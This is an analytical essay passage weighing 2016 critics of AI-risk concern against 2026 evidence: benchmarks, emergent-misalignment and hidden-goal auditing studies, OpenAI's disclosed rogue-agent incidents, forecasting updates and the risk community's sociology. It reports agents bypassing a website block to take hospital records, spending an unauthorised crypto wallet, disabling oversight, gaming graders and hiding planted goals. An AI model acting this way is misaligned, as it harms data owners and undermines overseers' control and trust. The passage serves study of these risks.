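Cegłowski also thought an AI would need a childhood, because intelligent creatures start out helpless and more intelligent species take longer to grow up. He argued that the first AI would have only humans to learn from, so it would have to develop at human speed, and we would be changing its "(figurative) diapers for decades" before it could enslave us.

The critics' claim that the technology was remote has failed, and there was already a counterexample when Chiang wrote about Silicon Valley in 2017. In a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), he mentions that AlphaGo Zero became the world's best Go player in days by playing against itself. A program can practise against other programs without either needing rest. The ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, run on an engine designed to handle at least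 1,000 frames a second.

Frieder's agents show how little task-specific training a model needs for an unfamiliar task. They had no training on the test games. They tried a few moves at a time, wrote down which rules they had confirmed or ruled out, and went back to these notes later. The best version scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card, with no internet access.

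But Cegłowski's next argument helps explain why this works. He complained that people who fear AI treat intelligence as something inside one mind, when most of it is spread across a civilisation. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he argued, they would take centuries to make a microchip. The ARC-AGI-3 paper similarly reports that AI models' ability to reason about a subject depends heavily on how much they know about it. Models get that knowledge by training on what a civilisation has written down, without having to grow up in one.

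This makes the argument less comforting than Cegłowski intended. Frieder's system was cut off from the world much as the castaways were, but it had a compressed copy of a large language model. A professor stranded with a good engineering library would have a much better chance of getting off the island.

### Cats, emus and scrambled eggs

Some of the technical objections would apply however quickly AI arrived. Cegłowski argued that a very intelligent AI could still fail to get its way, because it would be stuck on a server and would have to talk others into doing what it wanted. He compared it to Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could know everything about cats and still fail, because he couldn't persuade an unwilling cat. Cegłowski also cited the Australian army, which went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s and lost.

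People are easier to persuade than cats, because they understand language and want things that an AI can offer or pretend to offer. Jones, who ran Turing test experiments with Bergen, describes the test as "a game about lying for the models" and thinks they seem to be really good at it. In the UC San Diego report, Bergen worries about bots that get people to hand over their social security numbers or vote for a particular party. Passing as human for fifteen minutes suggests that a machine without a body could get people to do things for it, though it is a long way from taking over the world. Cegłowski's emu example is also selective, since he could have picked the dodo, which died out after humans arrived.

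He thought a superintelligence might not bother with any of this, and gave the example of a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. That is a fair point about minds in general, but companies select for AI models that get things done. A model that did nothing in an ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, would score zero.

In the 2017 passage that New Savanna reproduces, Chiang wrote that the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero weren't useful for physical tasks, and that a robot able to make scrambled eggs in someone's kitchen was still "a long way" off. The results from 2026 do little to refute him. The ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to move, include an undo button and are designed not to require quick reflexes, while a robot cooking eggs has to act before they burn. His claim is also nearly untestable as worded, because "a long way" could mean five years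 or fifty.

Chiang used the robot to explain why he wasn't concerned about superintelligence, but it was a poor reason. A system can write software, prove theorems and talk to people without being able to cook. If machines learn to do most office work before they can make breakfast, as now seems possible, the lack of a robot that can cook is weak evidence about how powerful AI has become.

### What the risk literature got wrong

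The people who warned about AI made technical mistakes of their own, and Cegłowski caught several of them. The biggest was about how a machine would learn what people want. In the literature he described, programmers would have to build in explicit definitions of human values, or the AI would grant wishes with disastrous literalness, like a genie. Cegłowski answered "Now go write the code" to Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI pursue what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together.

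Nobody could define all the terms in an ordinary request, but building a machine that understands such requests didn't require it. The researchers in the Turing test experiment described a character in plain English, and GPT-4.5 filled in the tone, the humour and the mistakes. Language models learned a great deal about human expectations from human writing. The picture of a brilliant machine that misunderstands a simple request because no one defined the terms has failed as a description of these systems. A separate worry is that a machine might understand what people want and do something else, and researchers have since begun to test this in experiments.

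Writers on AI risk also expected an artificial mind to be alien by default. In Cegłowski's version of the argument, it would be dangerous just as a plant from another planet would probably be poisonous. But developers trained their models on human writing rather than picking a mind at random from all possible ones, and the result was familiar enough that interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than the real person. This is only weak evidence that its motives are familiar, since it was much less convincing without instructions to play a particular persona.

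Cegłowski also made fun of a real claim about speed, that a machine could go from human level to far beyond it "in a very short span of time". In his version, a joke-telling robot becomes tens of thousands of times funnier than any human over a weekend, a timescale he made up. No AI has made that jump so quickly. Progress has come through a series of models that large companies trained and released months apart.

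But those months are getting shorter. The first ARC-AGI puzzles appeared in 2019. The winners of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them, and the best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%. The second set came out in March 2025, and that year's winning team solved 24%. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner reached 91.25%. Astra got through the third set in about six months. This is much slower than a weekend and much faster than the decades Cegłowski expected. A takeoff over days hasn't happened yet, but under the theory it would begin only once AI can do its designers' work without them.

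The nanotechnology has fared worst. Cegłowski quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an AI that secretly builds tiny replicators and then, all over the globe, releases nerve gas or "target-seeking mosquito-like missiles". No such technology exists. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it, because he offered it as one illustration of how a superintelligence might win. But it was a bad illustration, because it suggested that the danger would have to wait for an exotic technology, when some of the dangers Jones and Bergen describe require only a chat window.

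### Powerful is not the same as catastrophic

The critics were mostly wrong about how far away powerful AI was. This does not make the people they criticised right about the catastrophe. The two questions fit together in a simple formula:

chance of catastrophe = chance that powerful AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader in 2016 was persuaded by the critics and gave powerful AI a 5% chance of arriving in her lifetime and, if it arrived, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her overall estimate of catastrophe was 0.5%. If she now considers its arrival practically certain, her estimate rises to 10%, twenty times higher, although she hasn't learned anything about whether such machines are dangerous. A reader who thought in 2016 that powerful AI would almost certainly be safe can still think so, and her estimate will still be tiny.

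The critics' arguments have therefore not held up equally well. Floridi's has fared worst because it relied entirely on superintelligence being implausible. The systems of 2026 are not superintelligent in the full sense, but concern about what comes after them is no longer laughable. Pinker mainly argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and a high score on a puzzle game isn't evidence against that. Cegłowski made both kinds of argument, so he has lost only part of his case. Matthews has retracted only his claim about the technology.

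The social explanations of the fear still hold in a weaker form, but the critics can no longer argue that, since the technology was remote, the fear must have come from the people who felt it.

One of Cegłowski's arguments now supports the opposite conclusion. Under the heading of "Slavic pessimism", he said that we can't build anything right, not even a secure webcam. He mentioned Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as computer code, where someone had exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. He asked how anyone could expect to design a perfectly moral superintelligence at the first attempt. He meant this as a reason to dismiss the whole scenario, but it is a good reason to doubt that the designers would succeed, and therefore to worry about the machines if they are coming anyway.

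## Whether the community behaved like a faith

If concern about AI was a religion, the people who held it should have behaved like believers as the technology advanced. Cegłowski thought they had picked a subject that no experiment could test, and Floridi thought they avoided dates that could prove them wrong. If the comparison holds, the community should also have produced sects, gurus and people who came to harm.

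### Bad advice about cars

In the Idle Words talk, given in October 2016, Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Nobody could experiment on a superintelligence, and that is still true, but the technology of the time was already good enough to test a simpler question, whether a machine might pursue the wrong goal. That December, OpenAI described a program that it had rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

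Researchers could learn little from a boat going in circles about machines that understand people and might deceive them. They needed language models to study those. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

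At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tried the same thing with bad advice:

1. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each question it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.
2. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer.
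3. They put 44 varied prompts to each copy, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.
4. Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers checked a sample of the worst replies themselves.

One copy was fine-tuned only on wrong advice about cars. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice did not become malicious, so the cause was the bad advice and not the fine-tuning itself. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

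The OpenAI team then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. Ten of the 2.1 million features strongly controlled the bad behaviour, and the team named the most important one the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the bad copies behave better.

Other researchers get the same effect with other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, fine-tuned one each on medicine, finance and sports. Each model gave 1,344 answers, eight to each of 168 questions from outside its subject. The shares of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

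Wang and colleagues published reassuring results as well as frightening ones, whereas followers of a faith would be expected to publish only the frightening ones. About 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model that had learned to write insecure code. When the training data came from real people rather than a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

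The results also differ in part from what the community already believed. In Bostrom's argument, a machine is dangerous because it pursues some goal without caring about people. The models in these experiments seem to have learned the role of a villain from human writing, which is perhaps an easier problem to fix.

### Looking for what a model hides

The belief that a machine might be hiding its real goals does look irrefutable, because a believer can dismiss any amount of good behaviour as part of the deception. To make the belief testable, researchers can measure how often an investigator would find a hidden goal if there was one.

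In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, and it had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

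With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to complete, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the network's internals did worse than this tool, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the rate to 22.3%.

Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden goal, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds an existing goal 58% of the time, it misses 42% of them, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and lowers the probability to about 4.5%. The weaker audit lowers it only to about 6.7%. Good behaviour is therefore evidence, but not very strong evidence. It is weaker still in practice, because an investigator with ten guesses and no way to check them wouldn't know which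 to believe. The best tool also helped much less with models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

### Lessons from Washoe

All these researchers created the problem they then studied, which raises the question of whether anything similar happens by itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a wider criticism of experiments on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

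Those attempts began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest sentence, Nim used 16 signs to beg for an orange. Terrace had hoped to succeed, but his analysis ended the funding for the whole field.

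Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in research on scheming: striking anecdotes, few control groups, and a habit of describing models in human terms. In one well-known experiment, the researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, saying that nothing else mattered. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism when given the opportunity. It may simply have been following its instructions, so the experiment shows that the model can scheme but not that it tends to.

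The criticism is fair, though it applies less to the emergent misalignment experiments, which used copies trained on correct advice as a proper control group. The criticism also gives little support to the comparison with religion. The scientists who taught apes to sign badly wanted a result, and they fooled themselves without belonging to a faith. Summerfield and colleagues asked for better experiments because they thought the risk should be taken seriously.

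One reply was to look for scheming outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accepted most of the criticism and collected more than 183,420 records of conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They scored each possible case out of nine and kept those with at least five points. That left 698 incidents, none of them catastrophic, in which a model appeared to scheme or did something related, such as lying to users, getting around safeguards or ignoring direct instructions. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject grew 1.7-fold.

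This answers the complaint that such behaviour occurs only in contrived tests. It doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because the researchers searched for posts about it, and people rarely post screenshots of a model following instructions. Growing use of AI agents could also explain some of the increase.

### Nineteen incidents

Better evidence comes from OpenAI, which had reason to keep quiet. In 2026, it set up a public page of incidents in which its AI agents did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The company had often taken months to notice them.

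In one case, an agent working on a research task requested hospital data from a government website, which blocked the request. The agent got around the block and downloaded 24 years of records, although it had written in its notes that this might not be ethical. In another case, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to finish its task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

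By 26 September OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some of the 19 incidents took place during training or testing, but none came from a test designed to provoke misconduct. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a separate catalogue, also excludes such tests but still lists 24 incidents from public documents, most of which its compilers believe happened in real use.

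The agents in these cases were trying too hard to complete a task, not plotting against humanity. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks training may have rewarded them for cheating whenever the automatic grader failed to detect it. This is a modern version of the boat in the lagoon. The agents' behavior also fits the community's older argument about instrumental convergence, since the safeguards were obstacles to completing the task.

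The community's discussion changed as evidence like this became available. In a sample of 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share mainly about practical dangers from existing systems rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. A program sorted the posts by their wording, and more cautious measures gave a smaller shift. Most writers continued to discuss both practical dangers and superintelligence.

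Cegłowski was right that nobody could test the main fear in 2016, and a catastrophe caused by superintelligence still can't be tested safely. But his comparison with string theory has not held up, because researchers can now make a model misbehave, find part of the cause inside it and reverse the effect. In January 2017, MIRI's author hoped that the work would feel like normal research within ten years, and much of it already does.

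### Naming the year

Floridi's complaint about dates was partly wrong when he made it. I. J. Good, the statistician who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Most readers could expect to live to see these dates, and all of them passed without such a machine.

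The belief survived these failures, as Floridi would have predicted. Yudkowsky later became reluctant to name years, but in 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100 up front, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended. If the world is still here on that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Floridi had wished that Singularitarians were as bold as Robert Metcalfe, who drank a pulped copy of his own failed prediction. Yudkowsky's bet is at least in the same spirit, although the stake is small.

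The boldest dated forecast came later, in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027". The scenario describes month by month how companies might automate all their programming by early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. It contains dozens of details that anyone could check within months.

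The group checked them itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, when more data had come in. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
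| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company valued at $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |

In the scenario, full automation of programming takes about 21 months from April 2025. At the estimated 65% of that speed, it takes about 32 months, until the end of 2027. Superintelligence then slips from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029.

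There is reason to be wary of people who mark their own work, but these two seem to have been fairly strict. They averaged over categories, although averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering pace of 75% or more in February. They also reported an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of programming tasks that AI can handle grew almost exactly on schedule by their original model, but only 66% as fast as the mistaken graph showed.

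### Later, then sooner

A religious group typically postpones the end of the world after the date has passed. The AI Futures Project changed its dates long before 2027 arrived, and in both directions. During 2025 Kokotajlo's best guess for an AI as good as top experts at nearly everything moved from about 2028 to about 2030. The group's dates then began to move closer again:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
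| Around the end of 2025 | AI replaces a company's programmers: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same milestone: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI replaces a company's researchers as well: probably during 2027 |

The April dates are medians, so the forecaster considers an earlier and a later arrival equally likely. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the change mostly with measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before models start to fail at it. Kokotajlo had thought that this length doubled every 5.5 months, but new data persuaded him that it doubled every four. That raises the growth over a year from about 4.5-fold to eightfold.

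Another of his reasons was weaker. Kokotajlo had assumed that an AI would need to handle tasks about three years long before it could replace programmers. He cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He may have been right, but nobody else could check this judgement. If enthusiasm or dread affects these forecasts, it probably does so through judgements like this one.

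The group still failed to foresee how soon AI would speed up AI progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later they abandoned those dates. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster, which was five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the version of their model with the fastest progress had given this a less than 4% chance.

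The forecasters published that figure themselves, and then changed their minds in the direction the evidence pointed. They now also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That change may be too large, since they call METR's report the biggest single source of evidence for it, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Their forecast also assumes, reasonably, that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. If 2027 passes uneventfully after a partial slowdown, people will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong.

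### Who was too slow

The AI Futures Project is only one group, and people may pay attention to it because its scenario turned out to be roughly right. Matthews's praise for Cotra and Wildeford's 2025 forecasts has the same weakness. Better evidence would come from many forecasters who answered the same questions before anyone knew who would do well.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament like this in 2022, asking experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events) about threats to humanity. On average, the superforecasters were much less worried about AI than the experts were. One short-term question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal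 standard in July 2025.

When the institute checked the results that year, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. But it found no relationship between how accurate someone was on the short-term questions and how likely they thought human extinction was. Neither people who fear AI nor sceptics can use the tournament to show that they are the better forecasters.

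In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd is hardly neutral, as he co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030. But he also acknowledged that his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low.

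That mistake is odd for someone who believes an apocalypse is approaching, since a believer should expect events too soon. The community's forecasts from 2025 erred in both directions. "AI 2027" predicted faster progress than occurred, and Todd predicted slower. Forecasters in a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite overestimated the score on the same software test, predicting 88% for the end of 2025 when the true figure was 81%, but underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half.

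Floridi's claim that believers avoid naming dates that could prove them wrong has failed. He has a better case on the second dogma he attributes to them, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by AI. Few people in the community have said what result would persuade them that powerful AI was safe. Even Yudkowsky's bet is a weak test of that belief, since if he loses, he can still say that the catastrophe will come in 2031.

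### Robes and masks

The last expectation is about what happens to people inside the community, and the critics can point to more now than in 2016, when Cegłowski described his imaginary visitors in robes.

The worst case is the Zizians, a group of perhaps a dozen people around a blogger known as Ziz, who had moved to the San Francisco area hoping to work on AI risk. The group combined ideas from LessWrong with radical veganism and a theory that the two halves of the brain can be separate people. It came to see MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, as corrupt. In November 2019 several members in robes and masks blocked the entrance to the centre's retreat, and police arrested four of them. The authorities have since linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Two of the dead were members, and one was a US Border Patrol agent who died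 in a gunfight in Vermont.

Other accounts describe groups that controlled their members without killing anyone. Leverage Research, a San Francisco organisation that had helped host early gatherings of effective altruists, wanted to improve the world through its own theory of psychology. In 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, wrote that staff lived and worked together, examined each other's minds in long sessions with their superiors, and came to fear that colleagues could harm them mentally. The same month Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, described her own psychotic episode and compared parts of her experience there with Curzi's. She thought secrecy and constant talk of the end of the world had contributed to the episode. Others who knew MIRI disputed how much it was to blame, and personal accounts can't settle the question.

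Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, looked into these groups in 2025 and counted perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs. Brennan's explanation partly supports the critics. In his essays, Yudkowsky holds out the hope of an art of thinking that could enable ordinary readers to help save the world. The community can't really teach such an art, so some disappointed readers look for someone who claims to have mastered it. Brennan also blames conditions that have little to do with AI, such as living with colleagues, depending on them for money and seeing nobody else.

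Suppose, for illustration, that each of the half a dozen groups had 20 members and that the whole community had 5,000. Then 2.4% of the community, or about one person in forty, would have belonged to one. Nobody has produced a similar figure for political activists, meditation centres or start-ups, which also attract idealistic young people and sometimes treat them badly, so we can't tell whether the AI risk community is unusual.

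The community's secular solstice is milder evidence of a religious form. Some rationalists have gathered for it each winter since 2011, with songs and speeches about darkness and the future of humanity. It is plainly a ritual, as its organisers would say, but humanist groups hold ceremonies too.

The comparison with a faith fits least well on charismatic authority. Yudkowsky is the nearest thing the community has to a prophet, but its largest funder published a low opinion of his institute's research, and prominent members have argued with him in public for years. The Zizians did follow a leader closely, and they treated the community's main institutions as enemies. One might expect a religion to produce a breakaway sect like this, but socialist parties have produced many as well.

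### A church for AI

While critics were comparing the fear of AI to a religion, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future. He set it up in 2015, and it came to public attention two years later. Its stated purpose was to help bring about a godhead based on AI. Levandowski expected machines to take charge of the planet because they would be more intelligent than people, and he wanted the handover to go smoothly. He hoped the machine would see humans as its beloved elders.

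The church never held regular services. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he said he was reviving it.

Levandowski's theology is close to what Cegłowski described, with an all-powerful machine that people should please while there is still time. But Levandowski thought it would be a mistake to try to restrain such a machine, while the AI risk community's purpose was to find a way to control it. Open worship of AI did appear, as the religious reading predicts, but it came from someone who welcomed the machine's rule.

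This expectation was partly right. Sects, rituals and serious personal harm all occurred, and anyone who predicted them in 2016 deserves credit. But they involved a small part of the community, and the people who ran its main organisations were more often targets of the sects than leaders of them. Taylor's account of MIRI is the most important exception because it concerns an institution at the centre of the field.

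## Who joined the field and who came to share the concern

Matthews complained in 2015 that the community's ordinary members were too alike, while Crawford traced the fear itself to sheltered lives. These claims are separate, because a narrow group can be the first to notice a real problem and a diverse group can share a mistake. If a narrow group has noticed a real problem, other kinds of people should come to share the worry once they look into it.

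### The members

Effective altruists have surveyed themselves since 2014. .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* includes answers from 2,352 people who considered themselves part of the movement. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so volunteers posted the survey wherever they expected to find some. LessWrong was the most common way respondents had first heard of the movement, at 20%.

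The 2015 survey did not ask about race. *Demographics II* (Gertsch and Barnett) gives a figure for 2017. The table also draws on Gertsch (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, and on *EA Survey 2024* for the 2024 country data.

| | Around 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 73.8% (2015) | 68.8% |
| White | 88.9% (2017) | 75% |
| Living in the US or UK | 63.4% (2017) | 47.9% |
| Median age | 27 (2017) | 31 |

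The movement has become a little broader, though probably less than the table suggests. The 2024 survey offered more racial categories than the 2017 survey, which had only four, and this may explain part of the fall in the white share. People from low- and middle-income countries made up about 7% of the 2024 sample, although more than four-fifths of the world's people live there.

Members were also unusually well educated. In 2018, 38% had a bachelor's degree, 27% a master's and 13% a doctorate, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 community demographics and characteristics*. *EA Survey 2019 Series* reported that a fifth came from the world's top 20 universities. Computer science was the most common subject in 2017, at 18.9%, compared with 16.1% for mathematics and 9.9% for philosophy. Matthews's computer science majors were therefore the largest group but far from a majority.

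Their moral views may matter more than their degrees. In 2015, 56% of respondents chose utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much they add to total well-being, and only 3% chose an ethics of duties. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about a quarter of professional philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge acts by their consequences. Someone who adds up well-being across all future people will find the argument about 10^52 lives much more natural than someone who doesn't, so the members' narrow range of moral views could easily affect their conclusions.

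Most effective altruists don't work on AI, so we also need figures for the researchers. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, recruiting them mostly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Most of the researchers were under 30, about 55% called themselves politically progressive, and four were conservatives.

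AI research as a whole is also very male. Element AI and Wired magazine found that women were about 12% of the contributors to three leading machine learning conferences in 2017. In a count of 21 conferences the next year, the share was 18%. The alignment researchers were therefore somewhat more male than AI researchers as a whole, and effective altruists were considerably less male.

Matthews was right that the movement was narrow, though, and computer science doesn't explain its shortage of people from poorer countries. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of the leading researchers at a major AI conference in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 18% in the United States. In the effective altruism survey two years later, China was one of dozens of countries that together made up the 7%.

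### From a dinner table to a profession

In 2015 Alexander joked that a tenth of all AI risk researchers had been to one friend's dinner parties. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. About three-quarters of the technical groups listed in the analysis date from 2021 or later.

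These totals are rough. The list includes Apart Research twice, and a researcher at a Cambridge centre commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. The list probably omits more people than it overcounts, because it covers organisations and so misses academics who work on AI safety without belonging to a group that uses the name.

A count of conference papers includes work by some of those academics. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify by subject all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. AI safety accounted for 9 papers in 2019 (0.3% of the total) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of that year's three conferences still to come. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported no known technical research agenda at the time that discussed existential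 risk from AI at length.

Most of the growth came from outside the AI safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to an organisation or funder in that community. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had one, or 16%. This count is a lower limit because it misses perhaps a tenth of the connections. It is also weak evidence of what the other researchers believe. A company that sells a chatbot wants to know how people trick it into breaking its rules, and a researcher can study that without expecting a catastrophe.

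The community still trains many of the newcomers. Its research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked in the whole field a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the people who run admissions greatly influence who enters the profession.

### How closed is closed?

A field can grow quickly while its members still hear only opinions they already share. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the community's forums, where the discussions inspire her to choose a career in AI risk. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers that members have posted online. The same community introduced her to the problem, led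 her to her career and provided her reading, and its members would probably be the readers of any paper she wrote.

Ahmed and colleagues call the AI risk community an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their study is a good account of how insularity could arise, but they deliberately leave out parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms like bias. We therefore can't use it to judge whether people worried about AI risk are any more insular than other academics.

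Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, made that comparison:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025.
2. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442.
3. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched terms from only one list, and as mixed otherwise. They classed authors in the same way, from all their papers.
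4. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If the pure authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about half. Safety researchers collaborated within their own camp only slightly more often than ethics researchers did, at 73.5% of their collaborations compared with 68.2%.

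The divide is real but moderate, and both sides maintain it. The headline figure makes it look wider than it is. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out all the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two camps. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate in general. A fairer measure is the share of pairs of safety and ethics authors who can reach each other through a chain of at most five collaborations, which was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network.

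Some researchers who know both camps blame the divide more on a lack of contact than on a disagreement about aims. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said the methods differ "but the mental structure is the same". Another felt that a conference meant to unite the two sides still leaned toward safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk gained freedom by building institutions outside universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

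Members also seem to misjudge each other's views. Most alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did. In a parallel survey, about 250 effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk but predicted that the community would put AI risk near the top. In such a group, someone who doubts the importance of AI may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone, and her silence can lead other doubters to make the same mistake.

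### What AI researchers thought

The second claim depends on people outside the community. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had written to 193 distinguished researchers honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 had replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it.

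| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
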